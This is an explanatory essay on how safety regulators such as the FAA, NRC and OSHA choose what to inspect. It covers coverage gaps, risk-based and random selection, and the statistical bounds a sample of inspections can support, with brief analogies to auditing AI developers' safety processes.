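# Sampling Design and Coverage Gaps in Regulatory Audits of Safety-Critical Systems

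## What an inspection programme samples and what a coverage gap is

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people, such as an airliner, a nuclear reactor or a railway signal. Regulators have time to examine only a small part of the systems they oversee, and they judge the rest from that part. Sampling design is how they choose what to examine. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for example, is the US agency that certifies airlines, aircraft and repair shops and inspects them against its safety rules. Outside auditors of artificial intelligence (AI) now also have to choose what to examine. An AI developer's safety process is the set of procedures it uses to look for and control dangerous behaviour in its models, such as tests before release and rules on who may approve a release.

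An FAA inspector has time for 40 checks at one airline this quarter. The regulator is responsible for 8,000 items there, including maintenance records, manual chapters, mechanics' training files, tool calibration and the work of outside repair shops. These items are the population. The inspector chooses from a list called the sampling frame, which contains only 7,000 of them because nobody told the FAA about one of the repair shops. If she draws her 40 checks at random from the list, each item on it has an inclusion probability (the chance of selection under the rule in use) of 40 in 7,000, or about 0.6 percent. Each of the 1,000 items at the unknown shop has an inclusion probability of zero. Regulators also select items by calendar or by expected risk, but under any rule each item has an inclusion probability, which may be zero.

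The vocabulary comes from survey statistics. Under *Coverage and frames*, Statistics Canada's guideline for official surveys, a frame must mark out the units in the survey, identify them and give access to them. The Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Transportation (DOT OIG), which audits the FAA, used such a frame when it reviewed aircraft repair stations. It drew 27 stations at random from a list, supplied by the FAA, of facilities that worked for US airlines. A random draw of that kind supports conclusions only about the stations on the list, not about any that the FAA had left off.

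Analysts divide the population into cells to tabulate results. A cell is one combination of organisation, area and period, such as one airline's manuals in 2025. Its prevalence is the true share of its items that have a problem, whether or not they were inspected. Nobody observes prevalence directly. The regulator has findings, which are the problems inspectors detected and recorded, and a finding rate, which is the number of findings divided by the number of inspections in the cell.

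Inspectors can notice a problem without raising a finding. In *The surveillance function*, New Zealand's Office of the Auditor-General reviewed the aviation regulator's files from 2002 to 2004 and described an inspector who watched a maintenance controller fit an altimeter without a leak test. The inspector wrote this in the report but raised no finding. In another file, an inspector called repairs to a pilot's seat questionable, noted that there was no time to pursue the matter, and raised no finding. Detection probability, the chance that an inspection reveals a problem that is present, must therefore cover both noticing the problem and raising a finding if it is to explain the number of findings.

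### The findings identity

One line of arithmetic connects these quantities:

expected findings = items inspected × prevalence × detection probability

The expected count of problems found in a cell is the number of inspections times the prevalence times the detection probability. This is because an item picked at random has a problem with probability equal to the prevalence, and the inspector detects that problem with the detection probability. The formula assumes that she counts at most one problem per item and never records a nonexistent one. If she inspects the worst-looking items first, the formula should use the prevalence among the items she picked, which may be well above that of the cell. The expected count is the average over many repetitions. Single counts vary around this average, and confidence bounds describe how much.

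Here are three invented cells at one airline, each with 1,000 items.

| Cell | Items inspected | Prevalence | Detection probability | Expected findings | Expected finding rate | Problems in the cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manuals | 40 | 5% | 100% | 2 | 5% | 50 |
| Training files | 8 | 25% | 100% | 2 | 25% | 250 |
| Engine shop | 40 | 25% | 20% | 2 | 5% | 250 |

A manager who sees only the findings will think the cells are equally safe. The manuals have few findings because they have few problems, the training files because they were rarely inspected, and the engine shop because its inspections missed most of the problems. Dividing findings by the number of inspections reveals the problems in the training files but not those in the engine shop, whose finding rate matches that of the manuals although it has five times as many problems. Neither the count nor the rate measures how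 well the inspections detected problems, so that information has to come from another source. A cell with no inspections has zero findings however common its problems are, and it has no finding rate.

United Airlines is an example of a count that is hard to interpret. After a run of incidents in 2024, including wheels falling off aircraft, the FAA examined the airline in depth and reported no significant safety issues, which may well be right. DOT OIG then audited the FAA office responsible for day-to-day oversight of United's maintenance. That office did about 40 percent of its on-site inspections remotely that year, according to *FAA Slammed in New Report That Found it Relied Upon ‘Virtual’ Inspections* (2026), a post on the airline blog Paddle Your Own Kanoo. DOT OIG reviewed 33 reports of these virtual inspections, and in nearly half of them the inspectors had marked 50 percent or more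 of the questions "not observable".

Broderick explains in *Audit Flags Nagging FAA Maintenance Oversight Issues* that FAA guidance intends this answer for operational obstacles, such as a question about de-icing that falls due in summer, and that DOT OIG considered it improper to use it to complete an inspection from a desk. In the identity, the detection probability for a problem behind an unanswered question is zero. If problems lie evenly across a checklist and the inspector can answer only half of it, 40 inspections can find no more problems than 20 complete ones would, but the tally is still 40.

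The FAA defended remote work by saying that it kept surveillance going when the office lacked people. That is partly right, since an inspector can read many records as well remotely as on site. But if the office had postponed the visits, as FAA policy provides when resources run out, the gap in coverage would have been visible. Behm (2026), who then headed DOT OIG, told Congress in *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities* that the vacancy rate among the office's inspectors was 33 percent. Behm also warned that the statistical models that help the FAA decide where to inspect next do not account for the extra uncertainty in virtual inspections. A low count from weak inspections can therefore enter the models as evidence of low risk.

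### Five kinds of coverage gap

A coverage gap is a part of the population that inspections miss, or examine too rarely or too superficially to support a conclusion. Gaps arise in five ways, and each needs a different remedy.

The item may be missing from the frame. DOT OIG (2009) told Congress that the FAA could not determine which facilities airlines used for outsourced repairs, because it relied on voluntary reports that its inspectors did not validate. An AI developer's register of models could similarly omit a version that one team adapted for a single customer. More inspections from the same list will never close this gap, and the missing items may not be minor. In its *Review of Air Carriers' Use of Non-Certificated Repair Facilities* (2005), DOT OIG found that airlines were sending scheduled and critical maintenance to shops without an FAA certificate, which they had formerly used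 for minor or emergency repairs. The Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit news organisation, reported that the FAA's annual inspections did not cover those shops, and linked the use of such shops to the Air Midwest crash of January 2003, which killed 21 people.

An item can also be on the list but have no chance of being selected. An inspection office that sends its staff out only in the daytime will never observe night work in an airline's hangar, even if that work is listed. An AI evaluator might have test questions in forty languages but run only the English ones. Survey statisticians deliberately exclude some units that are too hard or too costly to reach. An earlier edition of the Statistics Canada guideline explains that even a properly random sample then supports inference only about the units that remained eligible. The exclusion does little harm if everyone who reads the results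 knows about it.

Thin sampling is a matter of degree. Broderick reports that the FAA had two inspectors for a United engine operation that handles more than 2,000 engines, and one of them was due to retire in 2026. An evaluator who asks a chatbot ten questions about medicines tests very few of the thousands that users may ask. How many checks are enough depends on the conclusion the regulator wants to draw, but the New Zealand files suggest that inspectors did not always consider how many they needed. The New Zealand regulator had no sampling method at the time and left the extent of each sample to the inspector's judgement. During a spot check of an operator that had failed its previous audit, an inspector skipped a fuel store some distance from the hangar for lack of time.

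Coverage gaps also develop as inspection results age, because an inspection estimates prevalence only at the time it was done. A developer that tested a model at release and has retrained it since has results for a system it no longer runs. In July 2002, inspectors gave another New Zealand operator a failing score for flight operations. Policy called for a follow-up, but the Office of the Auditor-General found that the inspectors had no further contact with the operator until July 2003. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, recommends that regulators evaluate all significant aspects of an operator at least once every twelve months, and this operator's next audit came about a year after the last. An interval can therefore meet the recommendation and still be too long, given what the inspectors saw on the previous visit.

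Finally, an inspection may be recorded even though no one examined what it was supposed to check. Southwest Airlines bought 88 used aircraft from foreign carriers. AirlineRatings' *Audit finds poor FAA oversight of Southwest put passengers at risk* reports that people to whom the FAA had delegated the approvals passed 71 of them based on summary documents, on the day the airline submitted those documents. The checks should have taken three to four weeks. Similarly, an AI auditor might read a developer's statement that it tested a model for dangerous abilities and mark the check complete without seeing any results. This gap is the hardest of the five to notice in a table of inspections, because the table counts these inspections as completed.

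### Inspecting a product and auditing a process

An inspector who looks for cracks in an aircraft's fuselage is inspecting a product. An auditor who checks whether the airline has a working system for inspecting every fuselage on time is auditing the process behind it. FAA rules required Southwest Airlines to inspect certain fuselages repeatedly for cracks, but DOT OIG found that the airline had no adequate system to ensure that it did. As a result, 46 aircraft made more than 60,000 flights without the inspection over a period of up to nine months. Someone who examined a handful of Southwest's aircraft might have missed all 46, or found one and recorded a single finding, whereas an audit of the process could have found the one fault that accounted for all of them.

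Product findings and process findings cannot be added together. Forty-six overdue aircraft and one defective scheduling system are the same problem counted in different units. Product findings also come from a population of aircraft and flights, while process findings come from one of procedures, records and decisions. A regulator has to decide which population it is sampling before it can calculate a finding rate.

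Operators can have sound written procedures and still do careless work, so process audits need to include some product inspection. New Zealand's inspectors checked small operators' management systems and also observed some of their activities. The Office of the Auditor-General supported this combination because it thought only observation could confirm that the systems worked. It also thought inspectors should look at more items where they had less reason to rely on the operator's own management. The FAA combines the two approaches in its oversight of repair stations. According to an older report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the FAA sends its own inspectors to the stations and also makes airlines responsible for the quality of the work they send out. For work that falls under the airline's responsibility, the FAA has to know whether the airline's process for checking it is effective.

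Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, makes the same distinction for AI. Technology-oriented audits feed inputs to a system and assess its outputs, while process-oriented audits examine how the developer governs itself, trains its staff, assembles its data and tests its models. He regards the two as compatible and wants the tests built into the wider audit. Outsiders can often test a model's outputs without the developer's permission, but auditing the developer's procedures requires access to documents and people that the developer controls. Mökander notes that safety auditors in other industries often struggle to get evidence for this reason, and that a safety audit can become a box-ticking exercise that creates a false sense of security. A process auditor's sampling frame may be a list that the company drew up, and an item missing from that list has an inclusion probability of zero, however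 well the auditor samples the rest.

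## How regulators choose what to inspect

A regulator that has a list of what it oversees still needs a rule for choosing what to inspect. It can inspect everything at fixed intervals, start with the items with the highest risk scores, follow up complaints and incidents, select items at random, or take a small sample and extend it if it finds problems. Most regulators mix these rules, and each tends to miss something different.

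*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares how 13 audit schemes choose their targets, to draw lessons for auditing AI. Five schemes require an audit of everyone under their rules. They cover nursing homes, children's products, organic labels, company accounts and California's greenhouse gas reports. Three others are voluntary, such as companies' audits of their own software. Complaints trigger the FAA's whistleblower investigations and the clinical trial audits of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medicines and medical devices. Device makers are selected for audit by risk, while the FDA uses both risk and complaints to monitor drugs already on sale. Only one scheme, which rechecks telecommunications equipment on the market, selects at random. Thirteen schemes from such different fields cannot show how common each selection method is, but Raji and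 colleagues noticed that public inspectorates with limited capacity tend to select by complaints or risk.

### Inspecting everything at fixed intervals

Under fixed-interval inspection, the regulator lists every organisation and inspects each one within a set time of its last inspection, whatever it believes about the organisation's safety. Results from one round are easy to compare with the next. The drawback is the inspector time required, because careful operators get as many visits as careless ones.

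New Zealand's aviation regulator audited every operator once a year. The Office of the Auditor-General thought the regulator could audit some low-risk operators less often, provided it had a sound way of assessing risk and made spot checks between audits. Australia's regulator already varied the interval, auditing high-capacity airlines every six months, smaller scheduled airlines and large charter companies every year, and general aviation operators at least once every three years.

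Operators can often predict when a regular inspection will happen. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients reported cleaner premises during periods when inspections took place. Fixed intervals therefore tend to leave a gap in coverage between visits, because inspectors may see an organisation at its best and learn little about how it runs the rest of the time.

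Coverage can also have gaps within each organisation, because an annual audit reaches every operator but examines only some of its records. New Zealand let the inspector decide how many to examine. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects commercial reactors, sets the number in advance. Its baseline inspection programme, part of the Reactor Oversight Process it introduced in 2000, applies to every operating reactor regardless of the plant's performance. For each area, such as fire protection or maintenance, a written procedure sets how often inspectors must examine it and how many samples they must complete. One sample might be a walk-down of a safety system, in which an inspector follows the pipes and checks that the valves are in the positions shown on the plant's drawings.

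These set sample sizes make it harder for an inspector short of time to skip an area, but they do less to ensure that each item within it gets checked. NRC inspectors use information about risk to choose which pumps and valves to examine, so a component that nobody considers important can go years without a check even if inspectors meet the area's quota every time.

The NRC is now revising the programme. An executive order of May 2025 required it to change the Reactor Oversight Process to reduce unnecessary burdens and respond to credible risks, and to issue final rules and guidance by November 2026. If the NRC lowers its sample sizes, inspectors could still visit every plant but would have less evidence about each.

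### Targeting by risk score

A regulator that targets by risk collects information that might predict problems, combines it into a score for each item, and inspects the highest-scoring items first until it reaches the number of inspections it can carry out. This can find many more problems than choosing at random. Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 workshops, of which 100 have a 30 percent chance of a serious problem and 900 have a 2 percent chance. The expected total is 48 problems, 30 of them in the high-risk workshops. If the regulator carries out 50 inspections and each detects any problem present, random selection finds 2.4 problems on average, because about 45 of the inspections go to low-risk workshops. If the score correctly identifies the high-risk workshops and all 50 inspections go there, the average rises to 15.

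The coverage gap consists of the sites that score low. In this example, 18 of the expected problems are in the 900 workshops that nobody visits. If the score is wrong about some of these workshops, no inspection results will reveal the mistake.

US law used to require the FDA to inspect domestic drug plants every two years but set no interval for foreign ones, although many drugs on the US market came from abroad. The Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act of 2012 replaced the two-year rule with a schedule based on risk. The FDA now ranks domestic and foreign plants together by risk score. The factors include a plant's compliance history, its recalls, the inherent risk of the drugs it makes, and whether it has had a recent inspection. The last factor partly replaces the old interval, because a plant moves up the ranking if the FDA has not inspected it recently.

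In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would make more unannounced inspections of foreign plants, which until then often had weeks to prepare. This affects the chance of detecting problems more than which plants the agency chooses. Inspectors can visit the same top-ranked plants and see more of their ordinary work.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces US workplace safety rules, must be even more selective. It has jurisdiction over about 8 million workplaces and, even with help from state agencies, visits less than 1 percent of them, according to *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist. From 1999 to 2014, OSHA ran a programme called Site-Specific Targeting, which combined a score with a lottery. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) uses the programme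 to study how OSHA could better choose which workplaces to inspect, and its appendix explains how the programme worked.

OSHA surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries each year and ranked them by their rate of injuries that led to days away from work, restricted duties or a transfer to another job. Roughly 3,500 workplaces with the highest rates went on a primary list and the next 7,000 on a secondary list. In 2008, a workplace qualified for the primary list with at least 11 such injuries per 100 full-time workers, or at least 9 that caused days away from work. All private workplaces averaged 2.3 injuries on the first of these measures in that decade. Each of OSHA's 81 area offices estimated how many inspections it could manage, and software drew that number of workplaces at random from the office's primary list. An office moved on to its secondary list only after it had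 inspected, or at least tried to inspect, every workplace on its primary list.

This programme could not select small workplaces, because the survey covered only those with at least 40 employees, or 20 from 2009. The injury rates were also two years old by the time OSHA used them. An employer that failed to record injuries could look safe, so each year OSHA added some workplaces that had reported very low rates or had not answered the survey. OSHA later revived the programme using injury summaries that employers file electronically, and updated it in 2023 and May 2025. The revived programme also targets workplaces with rising injury rates.

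Risk ratings help only if they change what inspectors do. The Office of the Auditor-General examined the files of five New Zealand operators with "very high" risk ratings and poor audit results. It found that the ratings led to more frequent visits but had little effect on how deeply inspectors looked. One operator failed its audit in August 2002 with 11 findings. At the next routine audit, a year later, inspectors did not observe three areas of its maintenance, including how it corrected and prevented problems. The regulator also knew that accidents were increasing among aircraft of 2,721 to 5,670 kilograms, but it audited their operators as often and as deeply as other operators.

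A regulator must also decide what the score should predict. If it wants a high finding rate, it will favour places where violations are easy to prove. Conversable Economist gives the example of US tax audits, which fall heavily on low-income people who claim a particular tax credit, because computer checks make their errors easy to prove. By contrast, ten audits of people with incomes above $10 million might find nothing in nine cases and recover $500,000 in the tenth. A safety regulator faces a similar choice between inspecting where it will find the most violations and inspecting where it will prevent the most injuries.

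### Responding to complaints and incidents

After an accident or a report of a hazard, the regulator decides whether the matter falls under its rules, how urgent it is, and whether to send an inspector. Workers, patients and customers are present when inspectors are not, so they can report night work, sudden changes and other things an annual visit would miss.

Such reports can be a good guide to what to inspect. Raji and colleagues cite research in which complaints about nursing homes predicted the homes' later inspection results. In another study, reports to the US system for suspected vaccine side effects helped predict real safety concerns with new vaccines. Reporting works best when the people reporting are well informed. For instance, taxpayers declare their income far more reliably when their employers and banks also report it.

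Inspections based on complaints miss problems that people do not notice or do not report. Residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to complain to city hotlines about their streets, so a city that repairs only what people report will neglect those streets. Early complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, however, seem if anything to have come more often from minority neighbourhoods. Because the bias can run in either direction, a regulator has to study who reports to its own system before it can correct for the bias.

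Some hazards give people no reason to complain until harm occurs. Passengers, for example, could not have reported that Southwest Airlines had missed its fuselage inspections. AI has a similar problem, because people often do not know that an algorithm played a part in a decision about them. Raji and colleagues recommend a national system for reporting harms from algorithms, but they also want public disclosure of which algorithms are in use and active outreach to groups that seldom report.

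Inspections prompted by complaints or accidents are also a poor basis for judging whether inspections work. A workplace that has just had a serious accident will probably have fewer injuries the following year whether or not anyone inspects it, because its bad year was partly bad luck. In Harvard Business School's *New study shows that workplace inspections save lives, don't destroy jobs* (2012), Michael Toffel explained that California's safety agency usually inspected after complaints or recent accidents, and that researchers could not use those visits to measure the effect of inspections without bias.

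### Selecting at random

In random selection, the regulator numbers the items on its list and a computer draws as many as the regulator can inspect. Each item has a known inclusion probability above zero, so operators cannot infer from their past record that they will not be inspected, and mistaken beliefs about risk cannot exclude any item on the list. But a random draw finds few of the worst cases when those cases are rare, as in the example of the 1,000 workshops.

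Random selection also lets researchers measure the effect of inspections. In 1993 California ordered its safety agency to choose some inspections at random, hoping to improve compliance. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces randomly inspected between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but did not. Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell 9.4 percent relative to the others, with a 95 percent confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) of about 2 to 18 percent. The cost of injuries fell 26 percent, with an interval of about 8 to 51 percent. The researchers found no sign of harm to employment, sales or the survival of firms.

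The study's injury figures came from workers' compensation claims instead of the injury logs that employers keep for the regulator. Employers tend to keep fuller logs after an inspection, which could make it look as if the inspection had caused injuries.

The US Department of Labor's review, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, rated the causal evidence as moderate because the inspections were random but the comparison group was not. The researchers did not know which firms the agency had drawn from, so they used uninspected firms in the same industry and region as the comparison group. The agency may have selected some of these firms but never visited them. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes a large bias less likely.

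OSHA's lottery allowed a stronger study design, because the area offices' lists showed which eligible workplaces were not drawn. Johnson and colleagues analysed 16,141 appearances of workplaces on these lists between 2001 and 2010, comparing those the software assigned to inspection with those it did not. They concluded that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9 percent. Conversable Economist quotes their estimate that this was worth about $125,000 to society, or 35 times what the inspection cost OSHA.

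The 9 percent is less certain than it looks. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the study, reviewed it in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* and reported the analysis that the researchers had committed to in advance, which covered four years instead of five. In that analysis, selection for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3 percent. Since only about 80 percent of the selected workplaces were inspected, the effect per inspection was 4 percent, or 0.8 injuries. The p-value was 0.07, which means that if inspections had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7 percent of the time. Arnold Ventures called the findings "highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence".

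Part of the difference between 4 and 9 percent comes from workplaces that were not selected in the lottery but were inspected later anyway. According to the published study's appendix, the programme had inspected 78 percent of the selected workplaces and 28 percent of the others by the fourth year after selection. Averaged over the five years, selection raised the share of workplaces already inspected by only about 50 percentage points. The published effect of selection was about 3.5 percent, which implies an effect of roughly 7 percent for an inspection. The difference between 7 and 9 percent depends on how the researchers modelled the timing and size of the effects. Together with the California study, this evidence makes it likely that inspections prevent injuries, but a regulator should not plan as if it knew the size of the effect.

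### Extending a sample that turns up problems

An inspector can also use the first results to decide how much more to examine. She might open ten training files, stop if all ten are in order, and take another twenty if one is not. If the larger sample shows more faults, she might examine the whole department. Careful operators then lose little time, and the regulator learns whether a fault is isolated. The Office of the Auditor-General recommended that, for New Zealand's small operators, problems in the initial sample should determine how much further inspectors look.

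In June 2002, the New Zealand regulator audited every part of one operator's operation instead of waiting for the routine audit due the next month. A spot check had revealed deficiencies in the company's systems, and the regulator's statistics, its previous audit and outside information also gave cause for concern. The inspectors issued 26 findings. By a follow-up check in August, only two still required action, and the next routine audit, in June 2003, produced no findings.

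The NRC's rules specify when a plant needs further inspection. The NRC grades the safety significance of each finding by colour, which runs from green through white and yellow to red in increasing order of seriousness. A finding of white or above leads to inspections beyond the baseline, and the NRC widens their scope as the problems become more serious. Performance indicators, which plants report themselves, can also trigger extra inspections. These include the number of unplanned shutdowns.

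This rule tends to miss faults when the initial sample is too small. If 10 percent of a company's training files are faulty and the inspector opens five at random, there is a 59 percent chance (0.9^5) that all five are sound and she stops there. With ten files, the chance is still 35 percent. An inspector who overlooks a fault in the initial sample also has no reason to extend it. The rule also fails if she notices a problem but does not pursue it, as happened with the pilot's seat in New Zealand.

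### How much targeting gains over chance

The strongest evidence for letting regulators choose what to inspect comes from India. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with Gujarat's pollution regulator. They doubled the rate of inspection at one group of industrial plants and required that the extra inspections be random. According to J-PAL, a research network that runs field experiments, each plant in the group was certain to be inspected in the first quarter of the year and had a 0.66 chance of another inspection in each of the next three quarters, or about three inspections a year on average.

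Plants that received the extra inspections complied only slightly more than the others, and the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose. To separate the effect of more inspections from the effect of choosing them at random, Duflo and colleagues built a mathematical model of a regulator that sees an imperfect signal of each plant's pollution and tries to reduce pollution as much as it can. They used the experiment to estimate the model's main parameters. In the estimated model, a regulator that is free to choose inspects half of the plants less than once a year, but may inspect those it expects to be dirtiest ten times. The inspections it chooses reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

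The regulator achieved this even though it had poor information about pollution. Targeting can beat a random draw even with an inaccurate score, as long as it sends inspectors to places that are worse than average and can improve. A regulator that ignored what it knew and chose plants at random would spend most of its visits where there was little to correct. The factor of three comes from simulations, however, and depends on the model of how the regulator and the plants behave.

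OSHA's programme offers a different comparison, because its list already contained only workplaces with high injury rates. Johnson and colleagues asked how many injuries OSHA could have prevented with the same number of inspections under other rules. Conversable Economist quotes the results:

| Workplaces that OSHA would have inspected | Injuries averted, relative to the actual programme |
|---|---|
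| Those with the most injuries in past years | 1.9 times |
| Those with the most injuries predicted by machine learning | 2.1 times |
| Those where machine learning predicted the largest benefit from an inspection | 2.2 times |

Most of the gain requires no machine learning. Conversable Economist suggests that averaging injury rates over four years helps because they fluctuate. A list based on a single year can include a workplace that had one bad episode in twenty years and has already fixed the cause. Workplace size probably matters as well. OSHA ranked workplaces by injuries per 100 workers, while the researchers' models predicted the number of injuries. A factory with 1,000 workers and a moderate injury rate can have more injuries to prevent than a workshop with 50 workers and a very high rate.

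Machine learning adds a little more benefit than the simple average, but it makes the choice harder to explain to employers. In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), Johnson, Levine and Toffel acknowledge concerns about transparency and fairness, and argue that agencies must weigh these against as many as 16,000 injured workers over the decade. A regulator that has to defend its choices in public can use the simple average and lose little of the benefit.

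The injury predictions were fairly accurate. Among workplaces that OSHA had not assigned to inspection, they accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in the injuries that employers later reported. The gains were also similar when Johnson and colleagues trained their models only on the 2001–2006 lists and applied them to the 2007–2010 lists, as OSHA could have done at the time. Predictions of how much a particular workplace would benefit from an inspection are harder to check, because nobody can observe the same workplace both with and without one.

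These estimates leave out any change in behaviour at workplaces that OSHA does not visit. Employers who knew they were unlikely to be inspected might take less care, which would reduce the gain from targeting. Johnson and colleagues looked for such an effect at the cut-off for the primary list. Workplaces just above it were 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected that year or the next than those just below. Yet among workplaces that OSHA did not select, injuries in the following year were about the same on both sides of the cut-off.

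That result is weaker evidence against deterrence than it may seem. The margin of error was about 12 percent in either direction, and about 6 percent in the most precise of three such tests, so the tests could have missed a modest effect. OSHA also did not tell employers that they were on the list until an inspector arrived, and the cut-offs usually changed from year to year, so employers had little opportunity to react to the threat of inspection. A published rule based on four years of injuries would be easier to predict, and Conversable Economist suggests keeping some randomness in the selection for that reason.

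All of these rankings also rely on the injuries that employers report. An article published by the Center for Progressive Reform, a US research organisation, argued that targeting by injury rate alone sent OSHA to many fully compliant firms and missed dangerous ones that reported inaccurately or had been lucky so far. The researchers proposed adding other warning signs, such as financial trouble and violations of other regulations. The Regulatory Review's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (2013) describes how they planned to look for the firms that OSHA had missed. They would count how many of the fatal accidents that OSHA investigated between 2010 and 2012 happened at firms that it could have inspected in 2008 or 2009 but did not.

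## What a sample of inspections can establish

An FAA inspector draws 60 maintenance records at random from an airline's list and finds nothing wrong with any of them. Some of the records she did not open may still be faulty, but she can use the sample to calculate an upper limit on how many are. She could not do this if she had chosen the 60 records herself instead of drawing them at random.

### When inspections find nothing

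Suppose 10 percent of the records are faulty. The chance that all 60 she draws are sound is then 0.9^60, or about 0.2 percent. A clean sample would be so unlikely that she can rule out a prevalence of 10 percent. If 2 percent are faulty, the chance of a clean sample is about 30 percent, so she cannot rule that out. By convention, the dividing line is a chance of 5 percent. The prevalence p at which n clean inspections have exactly that chance satisfies

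(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a random sample of n inspections finds no violations, the 95 percent upper bound on prevalence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 4.9 percent for n = 60. For samples of more than about 30, 3/n is a good approximation, known as the rule of three. The "95 percent" means that, whatever the true prevalence, at most 5 percent of random samples will produce a bound below it. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the formula for small clinical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. They warn against concluding from such a trial that a treatment is harmless.

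This assumes that the inspector notices every fault in the records she opens. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing the harms of medical treatments, recommends asking of any report of zero events how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long. In an audit, if the inspector has probability d of noticing a fault that is present, the chance of n clean inspections is (1 − p × d)^n. The sample then limits only the product p × d, so the inspector has to divide the bound by d to get a bound on prevalence.

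| Clean inspections | Upper bound if inspections detect every problem | Upper bound if they detect half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 51.8% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 14.4% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 9.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.0% |

If nobody knows the detection probability, a clean sample gives no bound at all.

The bound also applies only to the list as a whole. If the 60 records come in equal numbers from six departments, each department has had 10 clean inspections, and up to 26 percent of its records could be faulty. Drug regulators use the rule of three in the same way for separate age and sex groups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. They also use it to assign a frequency to side effects that did not appear in trials and were reported only after the drug went on sale, which can make those side effects look more common than they are.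 A regulator would make a similar mistake by treating the 26 percent as an estimate. The figure is high because each department had few inspections, and the true prevalence of faulty records in a department may be zero.

So far the size of the list has played no part. It matters when inspectors examine a large share of the items. *Missing data as data* gives the intuition: if 99 percent of a city's residents report no burglaries, that is much better evidence that there were none than if 10 percent do. Suppose the list has only 100 records and the inspector opens 60. If three records are faulty, the chance that all three are among the 40 she did not open is 40/100 × 39/99 × 38/98, or 6.1 percent. For four faulty records it is 2.3 percent. She can therefore rule out four faulty records but not three. For a list of N items, a close approximation to the largest number of faulty items she cannot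 rule out is

(1 − 0.05^(1/n)) × (N − (n − 1)/2)

With N = 100 and n = 60, this gives 3.4, which agrees with the exact calculation. With the same sample size and the 7,000 items on the FAA inspector's list, it gives about 340, or 4.85 percent, almost the same as without the correction. Requiring inspectors to check a fixed percentage of items therefore gives very uneven assurance. If every inspection in a one percent sample is clean, the bound is about 26 percent for 1,000 items (10 inspections) but 0.4 percent for 70,000 items (700 inspections).

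### Intervals based on few findings

If the inspector finds two faulty records among the 60, her best estimate of prevalence is 3.3 percent. The standard 95 percent interval, called the Wald interval, extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The standard error here is the square root of 0.033 × 0.967 / 60, so the interval runs from −1.2 to 7.9 percent. A negative prevalence is impossible, and the upper end is too low. An exact calculation from the binomial distribution, which uses the same reasoning as the zero-findings bound, gives 0.4 to 11.5 percent. With no findings, the Wald interval runs from zero to zero, which wrongly implies that 60 inspections can prove every record sound.

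The Wald interval assumes that estimates from repeated samples follow a bell curve, so it is unreliable when most samples contain only a few problems or none. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, measured how unreliable it is in small audits. CleanScore is a method for checking whether an AI model does better on published test questions than on reworded versions of them, which can be a sign that it saw the published questions in training. The researchers constructed artificial populations of test questions and calculated exactly how often a nominal 95 percent interval would contain the true average difference. To do this, they listed every possible composition of the sample and weighted each by its probability.

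The worst case was an audit of 50 questions drawn from a population of 1,000 in which few questions showed any difference. The 95 percent interval contained the true value in only 91.3 percent of samples. That share rose to 94.7 percent with 200 questions and 95.0 percent with 500. Opoku and Banahene therefore use a more cautious interval when an audit has fewer than 200 questions, or fewer than 30 that show a difference. The cautious interval assumes nothing about the shape of the data, but it can be too wide to be useful. For one model, 22 of 200 questions showed a difference, and switching to the cautious interval increased the margin of error from 3.2 to 19.2 percentage points.

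Those populations consisted of differences in test scores, and intervals from inspections of rare faults can contain the true value much less often. If 20 of 1,000 records are faulty and an inspector opens 50 at random, there is a 35 percent chance that she finds none. Her Wald interval then runs from zero to zero, so Wald intervals can contain the true prevalence in at most 65 percent of samples. For yes-or-no results like these, an exact interval can be calculated. It is much narrower than the one Opoku and Banahene fall back on, so a regulator with few findings should use it.

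### Dividing inspections among strata

A purely random sample can by chance include very few items from an important area. To prevent this, a regulator can divide the population into groups, called strata, and draw a separate random sample from each. It then combines the results, weighting each stratum by its share of the population. The regulator still has to decide how many inspections each stratum gets.

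Proportional allocation gives each stratum the same share of the inspections as it has of the items. In symbols, n_h = n × N_h / N, where n_h is the number of inspections in stratum h, N_h is its number of items, and n and N are the totals. Neyman allocation also takes into account how much the items within a stratum differ from one another:

n_h = n × (N_h × S_h) / (sum of N × S over all strata)

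S_h is the standard deviation within the stratum. For items that are either faulty or sound, it is close to the square root of p × (1 − p), where p is the share of the stratum's items that are faulty. It is highest when half the items are faulty and zero when all are alike, in which case a single inspection would show the condition of them all. *Stratified Sampling* (2025), a university lecture on survey design, notes that the Russian statistician Alexander Chuprov found the Neyman allocation formula in 1923, eleven years before Jerzy Neyman.

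Suppose the FAA has 160 inspections for an airline with 8,000 items in three strata:

| Stratum | Items | Prevalence | S_h | Proportional | Neyman | Neyman, if the estimate of S_h for the engine shop is zero |
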